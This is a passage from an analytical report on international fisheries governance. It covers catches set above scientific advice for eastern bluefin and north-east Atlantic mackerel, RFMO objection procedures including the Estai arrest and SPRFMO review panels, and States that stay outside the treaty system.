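The boats stayed below the permitted level in 2024, though they had no need to fish less because of the rule.

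The IOTC's experience with the same species was worse. Its 2016 control rule produced a limit of about 470,000 tonnes a year for 2018–2020, but the fleets caught about 600,000 tonnes in 2018, nearly 30% more. They also exceeded the next limit, about 514,000 tonnes a year for 2021–2023. The formula worked as intended both times, but the members had not divided the total into national quotas, so no country was clearly responsible for the excess.

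The stock still remained healthy, and the limit for 2024–2026 rose to about 629,000 tonnes. Skipjack grow and breed quickly enough to withstand mistakes that would deplete bluefin, so this outcome is weak evidence that the rule works.

Saving Seafood reported that in May 2026, after years of yellowfin overfishing, the IOTC agreed on a total catch limit and national quotas for 2027–2028. National quotas make it possible to identify which members have exceeded their limits, though they don't guarantee compliance.

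### Two verdicts on the world's stocks

In May 2023 the parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement met in New York to review it. A United Nations report found that the overall state of straddling and highly migratory stocks had not improved since 2016. About 18 stocks had improved and 14 had worsened. Among assessed highly migratory stocks, the share classed as overfished had risen from 36% to 40%.

Less than three years later, Manuel Barange of FAO wrote in INFOFISH International's *Oceans beyond borders matter for people, planet and prosperity* (2026) that "almost 90 percent of the major tuna stocks" were at sustainable levels. Both statements can be true because they cover different fish. The United Nations' *Status of highly migratory fish stocks* includes sharks, marlins, squid, cod and hake as well as tuna. If 18 of 20 tuna stocks and 30 of 60 other stocks were in good condition, for example,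 the share would be 90% for tuna but 60% for all 80 stocks.

Sharks lower the average considerably. The 2023 report classed about 65% of the shark species with usable information as overfished. FAO's 2025 review was more favourable, but it still found only 57% of assessed highly migratory shark stocks at sustainable levels, compared with 87% for tuna (figures reported by World Fishing).

Tuna stocks look even healthier when weighted by catch. World Fishing reports an ISSF finding that 97% of the world's commercial tuna catch comes from stocks at healthy abundance. Skipjack and yellowfin make up more than 73% of the catch of tuna and similar species, so small stocks in poor condition hardly affect the 97% figure.

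Timing may also explain some of the gap. The 2023 list still classed Pacific bluefin as overfished, but a later assessment found that the stock had probably reached its second rebuilding target by about 2021.

The review's evidence was limited. About 30% of stocks had no assessment, up from a quarter in 2016, and data on straddling stocks were too poor to show a reliable trend. Only 13 of the 92 parties answered the questionnaire, and their answers tended to focus on progress. The finding of no overall improvement is therefore weak evidence that the Agreement has failed, but it does not support the claim that the Agreement has generally succeeded.

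The parties repeated their 2016 recommendation that States set reference points for specific stocks. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Review Conference on the UN Fish Stocks Agreement* (2023), they will not hold the next review before 2028.

### Can the rules take the credit?

Most management procedures for tuna took effect only in the 2020s, often when the fish were already recovering. For many stocks, good condition is therefore doubtful evidence that harvest strategies work, though Galland and Miller treat it as a sign that they do. Pacific bluefin rebuilt from about 2–3% of its unfished level without a full management procedure. Soh and Scott attribute the recovery to cuts in the catch of young fish, coordinated measures on both sides of the Pacific, and better breeding than scientists had assumed.

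*Effective Fisheries Management Instrumental in Improving Fish Stock Status* (2020), by Ray Hilborn and colleagues, offers a broader test, using trends for assessed stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, regions with less-developed management had three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance of intensively managed regions.

That is a large difference, but the study didn't isolate the effect of control rules. Countries that manage fisheries intensively also tend to be richer. They can pay for surveys and patrols, and their fishers may have other jobs available when catches fall. Their stocks also differ from other countries' in how fast they grow and how long fleets have fished them.

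Following the same stocks over time removes some of these differences. In 2021 Michael Melnychuk and colleagues compiled management histories for 288 assessed fisheries and estimated how each stock's trend changed after governments introduced new measures. Rebuilding plans for overfished stocks had the strongest effect. Control rules that tie catches to biomass also helped, as did ratifying international fishing agreements. Stocks did better as governments added more measures.

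This is better evidence that rules contribute, although the timing of their adoption can still distort the results. Governments usually adopt a rebuilding plan when a stock is at its lowest, often after several bad breeding years. Average years would then bring some recovery even if the plan did nothing. Control rules can have the opposite timing, because members accept them most easily when a stock is already growing and the formula would allow a larger catch. Both studies also depend on stock assessments, which Edgar and colleagues found tend to overstate recoveries.

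The evidence supports active management as a whole, including regular surveys and limits that governments enforce. There is much weaker evidence that a formula restrains fishing more than bargaining among the same members would. Testing this would take cases in which the formula required a large cut, and the tuna procedures have produced almost none.

Pacific saury may provide a test of whether such rules work when they require less fishing. The United Nations list classed this small fish as unlikely to be overfished in 2016, but as overfished with high certainty by 2023. The North Pacific Fisheries Commission responded by adopting its interim rule. The formula required members to fish less from the start, unlike rules adopted elsewhere for growing stocks.

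## Why were catches set above scientific advice?

ICCAT had no harvest control rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna in 2006, so its members could decide how far to follow their scientists' advice. The scientists advised catching no more than about 15,000 tonnes a year from the eastern stock. The members set the total allowable catch (TAC) for 2007 at 29,500 tonnes, and the scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000 tonnes that year.

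*Estimating Natural Mortality of Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Using Acoustic Telemetry* explains that ICCAT manages the species as two stocks, divided by the 45°W meridian. The western stock spawns in the Gulf of Mexico. The eastern stock spawns in the Mediterranean and supplies most of the catch.

### Eastern bluefin, 2006–2011

The table gives the figures in thousand tonnes, rounded. A dash means no estimate is listed.

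| Year | Scientists' advice | TAC | Reported catch | Scientists' estimate of the true catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 26 or less | 32 | 31 | 50 |
| 2007 | 15 or less | 29.5 | 35 | 61 |
| 2008 | 15 or less | 28.5 | 24 | – |
| 2009 | 8.5 to 15 | 22 | 20 | – |
| 2010 | 8.5 to 15 | 13.5 | 11 | – |
| 2011 | 13.5 or less | 12.9 | 10 | – |

The 2007 decision lowered the TAC by 8%. Following the advice would have lowered it by 53%. Because the fleets were actually catching about 50,000 tonnes, they would have had to cut their catch by 70%. Countries had built or subsidized far more boats than the advised catch of 15,000 tonnes could support.

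The reported catch was low partly because bluefin are hard to weigh. Purse seiners net them alive and tow them to sea cages, where farmers fatten them for months before sale, so the weight at capture is an estimate. A country that had used up its quota also had little reason to report more. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, used the trade records of 25 countries instead of these reports, and estimated that catches between 2005 and 2011 were 44% above the quotas.

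In 2008 an independent panel reviewed ICCAT at the commission's request. It found the rules reasonably sound but blamed the members for not following them, and called the management of eastern bluefin an "international disgrace". ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review* quotes the panel's warning that "collapse could be a real possibility". The panel recommended suspending the fishery until members complied. Greenpeace urged ICCAT to suspend it, but that November the members set a total allowable catch of 22,000 tonnes, still well above the scientific advice.

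In 2009 Monaco turned to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, and proposed listing Atlantic bluefin in the category that prohibits international commercial trade. Japan bought most of the catch, so a listing would have cut the fleets off from their main market. ICCAT's scientists found it very likely that the stock was below 15% of its unfished size, which supported the proposal.

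In November 2009, four months before the CITES vote, ICCAT cut the TAC to 13,500 tonnes. The measure also required members to suspend the whole fishery in 2011 if the scientists found a serious threat of collapse. This came close to the automatic closure that States had refused to put in the Fish Stocks Agreement, though it did not define "serious threat". In March 2010 the CITES parties, meeting in Doha, rejected Monaco's proposal by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. Japan had argued that ICCAT was the right body to manage the fish.

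### What brought the stock back?

ICCAT lowered the TAC again for 2011, to 12,900 tonnes, although the trade ban had failed. It also shortened the purse seine season to a month, required members to scrap or idle excess boats, and put observers on vessels and farms. Since 2008 it had required a catch document to accompany each consignment of bluefin from boat to market, so importers could refuse fish without one.

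The stock recovered faster than most people expected. The TAC rose from 13,500 tonnes in 2014 to 23,655 in 2017, according to *More landings for higher profit*, and was due to reach 36,000 by 2020. A second independent review followed in October 2016, *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar, 2016). According to Pew's *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016), it found that ICCAT's management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, but that bigeye was now a concern.

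The TAC was within the scientifically advised range from 2010, but the advice had hardly changed since 2006. Something other than the advice must therefore explain why members accepted in 2009 what they had refused in 2006 and 2008.

The threat of a trade ban fits the timing better. The members that wanted to keep bluefin out of CITES needed to show that ICCAT could manage it before the vote in March 2010. The threat doesn't explain as well why they kept the TAC low after winning the vote. They may have feared another proposal at the next CITES conference, or the new controls may have made the lower catches easier to maintain.

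Enforcement probably accounts for more of the fall in catches than the lower TACs do. Between 2007 and 2010 the catch fell by about 50,000 tonnes, from an estimated 61,000 to a reported 11,000, while the TAC fell by only 16,000 tonnes. Boats caught about 31,500 tonnes more than the TAC in 2007, and ending that excess accounts for nearly all the rest of the fall. The reported 2010 catch may be too low, judging by the trade records. But even if boats exceeded that year's TAC by 44%, they caught about 19,000 tonnes, more than two-thirds below the 2007 estimate.

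Natural factors also contributed to the recovery. Eastern bluefin first spawn at about four years old, so fish that joined the adult stock by 2010 had hatched before the deepest cuts. Scientists identified an unusually large number of fish that hatched in 2003. ICCAT raised the minimum size for most of the fishery from 10 to 30 kilograms in 2007, so more of those fish had a chance to breed before boats could legally land them.

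All of this happened within a few years, so nobody can measure the effect of each cause separately. The good breeding years supplied the fish, and the fall in catches let more of them survive. The advice achieved little until members had a reason to follow it and a way to check each other's catches.

### A formula for the total

In 2022 ICCAT adopted a management procedure for both bluefin stocks. In the preamble to the measure, the commission recalls that it "often had difficulties in deciding the Total Allowable Catch" (TAC) from scientific advice (ICCAT, 2022). The procedure sets the TAC for three years at a time. Scientists still assess the stocks, but less often, and ICCAT notes that they no longer have to advise on the TAC every year.

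The first eastern TAC under the procedure was 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023–2025. ICCAT (2025) raised it by 19.3%, to 48,403 tonnes, for 2026–2028. The western TAC rose by 13%, to 3,081.6 tonnes. The eastern TAC is now 64% higher than the 2007 TAC, but still well below what the boats caught that year.

Although the formula had produced the total, members reached agreement only after "long and intense discussions", which also covered how to divide the catch. Europêche, the European fishing industry's association, complained that the meeting had focused almost entirely on bluefin and left other urgent matters aside.

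The European Union's quota shows why a rising total makes division easier. The quota rose by 3,661 tonnes to 25,164, according to World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota*, but the EU's share of the TAC fell from 53% to 52%. The EU could give up a percentage point to other members and still catch 17% more fish. If the TAC had fallen by 19.3% instead, the same change in shares would have reduced the EU's catch by about a fifth.

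ICCAT also checks how each country will keep to its quota. In its review of fishing plans for 2026, ICCAT (2026) asked Albania to state the quota of every vessel over 24 metres. Another member asked why Albania's farms planned to take in more fish than its quota allowed. Albania explained that the figure included live fish carried over from 2025, and the panel endorsed its revised plan.

### North-east Atlantic mackerel

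The coastal States that fish north-east Atlantic mackerel repeatedly accepted the total catch that ICES advised, but they could not agree on how to divide it. Each then set its own quota, and together the quotas exceeded the total.

Norway, the EU, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all have mackerel in their waters for part of the year, and Russian boats catch it on the high seas. The fish spread north-west into Icelandic waters in the 2000s, and Iceland began to claim a substantial share. Granting it would have meant smaller shares for the older participants. A State can defend a claim by pointing to where the fish live now, where they lived when the last shares were agreed, or how much its own boats have caught. These criteria lead to different shares, and biology can't determine which is fair.

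WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* reports that mackerel catches had exceeded scientific advice in all but one year since 1998, by an average of 33% over the last decade. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat* gives an average of 39% over 15 years. In 2025, the advised catch was about 577,000 tonnes and the estimated catch was about 755,000 tonnes.

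In September 2025, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. That was 70% less than the previous year's advice and 77% less than the estimated catch. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025) put the spawning stock below both the precautionary buffer and Blim, the limit reference point. The States had no agreed long-term management strategy that specified how to respond.

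When the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) met that November, some members opposed setting a total allowable catch (TAC) in line with the scientific advice, according to Saving Seafood. A month later, Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own deal. It brought Iceland into the arrangement between the other three described in IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). The *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* set a TAC of 299,010 tonnes and gave 30.55% to the UK, 26.40% to Norway, 12.00% to the Faroe Islands and 10.50% to Iceland. That left 20.55% for the EU, Greenland and Russia.

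The four governments had agreed on shares of a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, which was 72% above the advice. World Fishing reports that they described this total as a catch scenario based on MSY. It was probably the catch from fishing at the full FMSY, without the reduction that ICES makes when a stock is low. For the example stock at a biomass of 350, leaving out that reduction would double the catch limit from 28 to 56.

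The rest of the coastal States had not accepted the remaining fifth. World Fishing reports an estimate that the deal would hold all coastal States' catches to around 107.5% of the TAC, compared with almost 118% without it. The cooperation was therefore useful, but it started from a total that was already too high:

| Figure for 2026 | Tonnes | Multiple of the ICES advice |
|---|---|---|
| ICES advice | 174,357 | 1.0 |
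| Combined shares of the four parties | 237,563 | 1.4 |
| TAC in the four-party deal | 299,010 | 1.7 |
| Expected catch of all coastal States | about 321,000 | 1.8 |
| Total catch implied by later reports | about 397,000 | 2.3 |

The second row shows that the four parties' quotas would have exceeded the advice even if nobody else had fished. The last row comes from two reports of the advice for 2027. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* puts it at 352,938 tonnes, and NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes it as an 11% cut in the catch.

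The European Commission warned of "irreversible damage" to the stock (*European Commission warns of 'irreversible damage'*). The EU had set only a provisional quota for the first half of 2026, which the European Commission (2025) said was based on the ICES advice. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* instead compared the new TAC with the 2025 TAC. The parties accepted a large cut, but a much smaller one than the scientists had advised.

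*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that the advice for 2027 is more than double the advice for 2026 because ICES now estimates that the spawning stock is back above the precautionary limit. A stock is unlikely to recover from below Blim in one year while fleets catch more than twice the advised amount. At least part of the change probably comes from revised estimates, since ICES had adopted a new assumption about natural mortality. The 2026 advice may therefore have been too low. That weakens the claim that the four-party deal harmed the stock, but the governments could not have known this when they signed it.

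In November 2026, NEAFC adopted the ICES figure as the 2027 mackerel TAC by majority vote, with Russia voting against. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*, citing Russia's fisheries institute, reports that the measure reserves 1,765 tonnes for Russia, or 0.5% of the total, with sanctions if Russia exceeds it. In June, the EU, the UK and Iceland had already committed to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

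### Why agreeing on a total is not enough

A State can want the total catch to stay at the advised level and still set a quota that helps push the catch above it. Suppose the example stock is at 500, the TAC is 80, and five States each believe they deserve 24% of it. Each sets a quota of 19.2, and together they catch 96. If one State accepts 20%, it loses a sixth of its catch, but the total is still about 93. It may also weaken its position in future talks, because past catches are one basis for claiming a share.

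If managers keep setting the TAC at 16% of the biomass and the fleets exceed it by the mackerel average of 33%, the true F is about 0.21 and the stock settles at about 470 instead of 600. The fleets use up the whole safety margin below FMSY and catch only about 4 more a year.

Managers could try to allow for the excess by setting a TAC of 67, so that quotas totalling 120% of it come to 80. But the States that had claimed the most would lose nothing by having done so, and all five would have a reason to claim a larger percentage next time.

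A higher total allowable catch (TAC) can make it easier for the parties to agree on how to divide it, because each gets more fish. This may partly explain the bluefin TAC of 2007 and the mackerel TAC of 2026. Governments may also have wanted to spare their fleets a sudden cut. A larger TAC serves both aims, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

ICCAT's members manage both bluefin and yellowfin tuna, but only bluefin has national quotas. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that catches have exceeded the total allowable catch for yellowfin for 12 years. Members again failed to divide it in November 2026, although their scientists had repeatedly asked for a sharing scheme. Bluefin is also more valuable and has much stricter controls, so the lack of national quotas may not fully explain yellowfin's excess catches. But fleets also exceeded an undivided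 catch limit for Indian Ocean skipjack.

Agreed shares did not protect bluefin in 2007, when members divided a total allowable catch (TAC) that was twice what scientists advised and then caught more than that total. A TAC restrains fishing only if it is low enough, the shares add up to no more than the TAC, and someone checks the catches. An automatic harvest control rule addresses only the first condition. States can also lawfully avoid some measures by formally objecting.

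Pressure from buyers has not been enough to settle the mackerel dispute. All the mackerel, blue whiting and herring fisheries in the region have lost their Marine Stewardship Council certificates because there are no lasting agreements, according to Fishnews. The threat of losing certification helped produce the South Pacific albacore deal, but that threat came with a deadline and the albacore stock was healthy. In October 2026 the north-east Atlantic States agreed to follow the ICES totals for blue whiting and herring in 2027, but again did not agree on how to share them. Fishnews reports that they also recorded that when one State set a national quota, it did not mean the others recognized it.

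Countries can agree on shares most easily while the total allowable catch (TAC) is rising, as the 2025 bluefin deal showed. The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents 58 companies, has urged governments to use the higher catch advice for 2027 to settle their shares. ICCAT may have less time to settle shares of yellowfin. Its scientists will assess the stock again in 2027, and Europêche warns that if they find the TAC must fall, members will have even more trouble dividing it.

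## How can a State lawfully escape a measure?

In many RFMOs, a member that loses the vote on a catch limit may file an objection and set its own limit. The Agreement's ban on reservations doesn't apply to RFMOs' catch limits. A State that objects still has its general duties under the Agreement, including those in Article 6, but the catch limit doesn't bind it.

### How an objection works

The IOTC, in the Indian Ocean, has a fairly typical procedure:

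1. Members adopt a binding measure by two-thirds of the votes cast.
2. The secretariat notifies all members, who have 120 days to object. The treaty does not restrict their reasons.
3. The measure does not bind a member that objects in time, but it still binds the others.
4. After the 120 days, the other members have a further 60 days to object as well.
5. If more than a third of all members object, the measure binds nobody, although members may still apply it voluntarily.

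The further 60 days matter because one objection makes the measure a worse deal for everyone else. Suppose ten States each catch 10 from the example stock and vote to cut this to 8 each, for a total of 80. If one objects and keeps catching 10, the total is 82. The other nine have given up a fifth of their catch, and the objector will get some of the extra fish this produces. If three more States object, more than a third will have done so, so the measure lapses and the catch can go back to 100.

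If all ten States vote, at most three can vote against a measure that passes. Three objections are too few to defeat it, so at least one State that voted for it must also object. If some members abstain or are absent, the missing objections can come from them instead.

Objections could also undo an advance agreement on how to respond if a stock declines. ICCAT, which also has an objection procedure, puts each new catch limit into a new measure. A member that accepted the albacore formula while the stock was growing could therefore object to the first deep cut the formula required.

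RFMOs differ in when a State can refuse and what it must do afterwards:

| | Open right to object (IOTC) | Limited right to object (South Pacific) | Consensus (CCAMLR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a State refuses | After adoption | After adoption | Before adoption |
| Permitted reasons | Any | Discrimination or conflict with the law | Any |
| Duty to adopt an alternative | None | Yes, "equivalent in effect" | None |
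| Outside review | None | Panel | None |
| Effect of one refusal | The measure binds the other members | The measure binds the other members | There is no measure |

CCAMLR's convention also lets a member opt out of a measure within 90 days of being notified of it, but a member that can block a measure beforehand seldom needs to opt out.

### The arrest of the *Estai*

In 1995, members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) had an open right to object. NAFO had just set its first total allowable catch (TAC) for turbot (Greenland halibut), at 27,000 tonnes. In February, a narrow majority voted to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Community 3,400. The Community accepted the TAC but objected to its share, and in March it set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, or 69% of the TAC. If every member had caught its full quota, the total catch would have been about 42,000 tonnes,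 more than one and a half times the TAC.

NAFO's rules allowed the Community to do this. Canada responded by extending its own fisheries law to Spanish and Portuguese trawlers on the high seas. On 9 March Canadian officers arrested the Spanish trawler *Estai* outside Canada's 200-mile zone. Normally only the flag State may arrest a fishing vessel there, and the Community called the arrest illegal. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice. The court never ruled on whether the arrest was lawful, because it decided in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction. Canada had excluded such disputes when it accepted the court's authority.

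Canada also accused the *Estai* of using a net with illegally small mesh. The Community's objection concerned only the quota, so it was no defence to that charge.

The two sides settled in April 1995. The Community gained from its objection, getting a much larger share than the February vote had given it. Both sides accepted observers on their vessels and stricter inspections, and Canada dropped the charges and repealed its rule against Spanish and Portuguese trawlers. Canada arguably gained from the arrest too, since it had wanted better enforcement.

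States adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement less than four months later. Article 10 requires them to agree on procedures for adopting measures in a timely and effective manner, but it does not abolish objections. In 2006 the Agreement's first review conference recommended rules to keep States that opt out of a measure from undermining conservation. NAFO's members amended their convention the next year. An objecting member must now explain its reasons and declare what it will do instead, and the dispute can go to a panel. The amendments took effect only in 2017, twenty-two years after the arrest.

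### Objections in the Indian Ocean

IOTC members have used their open right to object to measures for yellowfin tuna, which fleets had overfished for years. In 2021 the commission revised its plan to rebuild the stock, and India, Indonesia, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia objected. Several of them are among the region's largest yellowfin harvesters, so the revised limits did not apply to a good part of the catch.

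Objections defeated another measure completely. Many purse seiners set their nets around drifting fish-aggregating devices, floating objects under which tuna gather, including young yellowfin and bigeye. In February 2023 IOTC members voted to ban this kind of fishing for 72 days a year. The European Union, whose fleet depends on it, objected, arguing that the ban lacked a scientific basis. More than a third of members eventually objected, so the ban did not bind any member.

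Under the procedure, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the EU's argument was right, and the objections would have had the same effect even if it had been plainly wrong.

### Objections that need a reason

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose convention took effect in 2012, has what the Fisheries Economics Research Unit at the University of British Columbia calls a "ring-fenced" objection procedure. Members first seek consensus. If the chair decides that they have exhausted all efforts to reach it, they can adopt a measure by a three-fourths majority. According to SPRFMO's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), a member then has 60 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that the measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with SPRFMO's convention, the 1982 Convention or the Fish Stocks Agreement.

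The member must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect". A panel, usually of three people, then has 45 days to report on whether the ground is justified and whether the alternative is equivalent. The objecting member appoints one panellist, the commission's chair appoints another, and the two sides agree on the third.

"Equivalent in effect" is a difficult test when the dispute is about shares. An objector that wants more fish gains nothing if its alternative must leave every member's catch unchanged. But if the alternative gives it more, either other members must catch less or the total catch rises. All three panels so far have faced this problem in disputes over jack mackerel, a fish found off Chile and Peru and in the high seas beyond.

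In the first case, decided in 2013, Russia claimed that its exclusion from SPRFMO's first catch limit was discriminatory and contrary to the convention (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings*, 2013). The limit was 360,000 tonnes for the high seas and Chile's waters, and Russia received none of it. The stock was in very poor condition, with spawning biomass estimated in 2010 at only 3% of the unfished level.

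Members had been arguing for years over whether Russia had fished there. Russia had reported a catch of 41,315 tonnes for 2010, when the *Lafayette* was the only vessel it had authorized. The SPRFMO *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) recounts that French officials inspected the ship in January 2010 and found no fishing gear. They later concluded that it was a former oil tanker converted to process fish. Peru's records showed that four of its own boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette* that year, so some members suspected that Russia and Peru had both counted the same fish. A State has a reason to overreport its catch when past catches help determine future quotas.

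The panel found that giving Russia no share at all was unjustifiable discrimination, but it did not let Russia add its own quota to the total. Russia could fish only once reported catches showed that the fleets were unlikely to reach 360,000 tonnes, and it had to stop if they did. Russia agreed to follow the panel's recommendations (SPRFMO, *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations*, 2013). The reported catch for the year was 353,123 tonnes, and in 2014 Russia received a quota of 13,445 tonnes.

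In 2018, Ecuador objected to its share of 0.2391%, or about 1,400 tonnes. The panel found no discrimination or conflict with the law, and found that Ecuador's alternative was not equivalent. In 2020, Ecuador agreed to let the measure apply in its own waters, and its share rose to 1.2638% without reducing any other member's percentage.

In February 2023 SPRFMO voted 13 to 3 to adopt new shares of the total allowable catch (TAC), which were intended to last ten years. Chile's share rose, three new entrants received 1,100 tonnes each, and all the other shares fell by about 8%. Russia's share fell from 3.2825% to 3.0230%, but its quota still rose from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes because the TAC had grown by 20%. Russia objected, claiming that the decision was discriminatory and conflicted with the convention, and set itself a limit of 35,452 tonnes. China also objected but withdrew its objection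 before the hearing.

The panel rejected Russia's argument that SPRFMO could not reduce the country's share without its consent, since no share could ever change under such a rule. It also found no conflict with the law. It concluded that Russia had not shown the new shares themselves to be discriminatory, but that members had adopted them in a discriminatory way. Members had negotiated for only five days over shares meant to last ten years, and three of the six members that had caught significant amounts of jack mackerel since 2017 had voted against. The panel thought the negotiators had paid too little attention to the interests of Russia and members in a similar position.

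The panel recommended a limit of 33,974 tonnes for Russia, 15% above its 2022 quota. This was 1,325 tonnes more than SPRFMO had given it, a difference of about 0.1% of the TAC for the whole stock. The panel considered the risk to the TAC slight because Russia often caught less than its quota. It also held that the TAC still bound Russia, and that members should set the total first, independently of how they divide it.

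The case still influences the fishery. The preamble to SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for Trachurus murphyi* (2026), the current jack mackerel measure, refers to the panel's findings on Ecuador's and Russia's objections. The measure gives Russia a 3.24% share, so Russia has recovered more than four-fifths of what it lost in 2023. The shares now run from 2024 to 2033, so members reopened their ten-year deal after a year. The measure doesn't explain the change, but the panel's criticism probably contributed.

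SPRFMO's procedure has worked much better than NAFO's did in 1995. Russia's objections ended with small adjustments, whereas the Community claimed more than five times its quota. But jack mackerel has been an easy test since 2013. The TAC for the whole stock has risen from 438,000 tonnes to 1,674,975, so a member could lose part of its share and still catch more fish. None of the three States objected to the total, and no panel has had to decide whether a fleet must accept a severe cut.

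### Waters where the measure does not apply

The 2023 findings also describe a much larger gap in the jack mackerel rules. SPRFMO's measures apply on the high seas, but they apply within a coastal State's own zone only if that State consents. Chile and Ecuador have consented and Peru has not, so Peru can avoid the measure in its own waters without having to object to it.

In 2022 the TAC for the whole stock was 900,000 tonnes, including 82,057 tonnes for waters outside the area covered by the measure. Fleets caught nearly twice that amount there, so the total catch was 59,028 tonnes above the TAC, more than forty times the extra amount that the panel later allowed Russia. Some members complained that Peru's catches had pushed the total over the TAC four years in a row.

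Where the measure applied, reported catches stayed within the limit in nine of the ten years from 2013 to 2022 and exceeded it by about 1% in the other. This suggests that the limited right to object did little to weaken the limit. The limit still did not cover Peru's waters, although scientists estimated that the stock was well above BMSY in 2022.

In its 2026 measure, SPRFMO asks non-consenting coastal States to make their "utmost efforts" to keep their catches within the amount left for them, now 143,904 tonnes. If they set domestic limits that may exceed that amount because the stock has changed unexpectedly, they must explain within 15 days how those limits are compatible with SPRFMO's. Peru still decides how much its boats may catch in its own waters.

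### Breaking a rule without objecting

An objection releases a State from a rule openly and in advance. A State that accepts a catch limit and then exceeds it has broken the rule, and the other members may not find out until the catch reports arrive. Fleets exceeded the Indian Ocean skipjack limit in 2018 without needing an objection.

If nobody follows up on such breaches, a State has little reason to object, because quietly overfishing attracts less attention than objecting and doesn't require an alternative measure. A limited right to object therefore depends on effective enforcement of the measures that members have accepted.

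ICCAT's members discussed this weakness in Brussels in June 2026. According to ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting* (2026), Japan noted that the organization already had a mechanism for following up on non-compliance but that it was "not yet fully functioning". Japan wanted members to find out why before creating new ones. The European Union agreed and pointed out that ICCAT has a schedule of actions graded by severity, but that the main compliance documents don't show how severe each case is.

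Paperwork is part of the problem. ICCAT's secretariat records every potential breach in summary tables, including those raised by non-governmental organizations, and sends the tables to members only 15 to 21 days before the annual meeting. Several members complained about the number of documents, and Senegal noted that the burden is heavier for developing countries and small delegations. Members suggested sending the tables earlier, reviewing some measures only every two or three years, and tracking each country's compliance over time. These changes are sensible, but they mostly concern how members find and sort breaches, and the meeting did not agree on any new penalty for a member that persistently overfishes.

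### The case for allowing objections

The main argument for allowing objections is that governments might otherwise refuse to join an RFMO, or would join only if every decision required their consent. A State that stays out is not bound by any of the RFMO's measures, while a member that objects to one catch limit still has to follow the other rules, such as those on reporting catches and carrying observers.

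Events before SPRFMO's convention took effect partly support this. In 2011 the countries negotiating over jack mackerel agreed on a voluntary limit of 60% of their 2010 catches. Cuba, the Faroe Islands, Korea and Venezuela did not accept it, and China offered a cut of 30% instead of 40%. States were already opting out of a voluntary limit, so a formal procedure at least made them give reasons and submit to a review. Russia has objected twice and is still a member with a quota.

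A right to object can also allow stronger rules than consensus would. In the example with ten States, suppose one State refuses to cut its catch from 10 to 8 but would accept 9. Under consensus, all ten might settle on 9, for a total of 90. With a right to object, nine States can cut to 8 while the tenth stays at 10, for a total of 82. This difference matters in practice, since SPRFMO's members tried and failed to reach consensus on the 2023 shares before they voted.

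The advantage disappears if five States object, because the total would then be 90, the same as under the compromise. IOTC's rules would cancel the measure before the number of objectors reached five. An open right to object is therefore most dangerous when a cut is large and affects many fleets. The limited right should be safer, because a State can't object merely because a cut is expensive. But a government that expects a panel to rule against it may oppose giving an RFMO such a procedure, and IOTC's members have not adopted one.

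## How are States outside the system brought in?

Unlike members that object to a catch limit, some States never join the organization that set it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a State that is not a party to it, unless that State consents. A boat flying such a State's flag can therefore fish a managed stock on the high seas without breaking any catch limit that binds it.

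Suppose the members of an RFMO fish the example stock at their target F of 0.16, and a fleet from outside arrives and fishes at an F of 0.04:

| Situation | Biomass | Members' catch | Outsider's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 600 | 96 | 0 |
| Members carry on as before | 500 | 80 | 20 |
| Members fish less, to keep total F at 0.16 | 600 | 72 | 24 |

If the members protect the stock, they lose a quarter of their catch, while the outsider catches more because there are more fish to find. Better management by the members therefore increases the incentive to stay outside.

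### Who is still outside

The Dutch government's record of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement listed 96 parties in July 2026, including the European Union. Albania was the latest to accede, on 24 June. An older list from the United Nations, the treaty's depositary, shows 93 parties, lacking only the three latest accessions, by Comoros, Sierra Leone and Albania.

Twelve States have signed the Agreement but not ratified it, including Argentina and China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. Signing does not oblige them to apply the Agreement, only to avoid defeating its purpose while ratification is pending. Peru, Mexico, Türkiye and Malaysia have neither signed nor acceded.

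Most of these States still belong to some RFMOs. China is a member of CCAMLR and SPRFMO, Mexico of the IATTC, and Türkiye of ICCAT. They consented to those bodies' treaties, so the catch limits bind them unless they object. The hardest cases are therefore boats whose flag State has joined neither the Agreement nor the relevant RFMO, and stocks that no RFMO covers.

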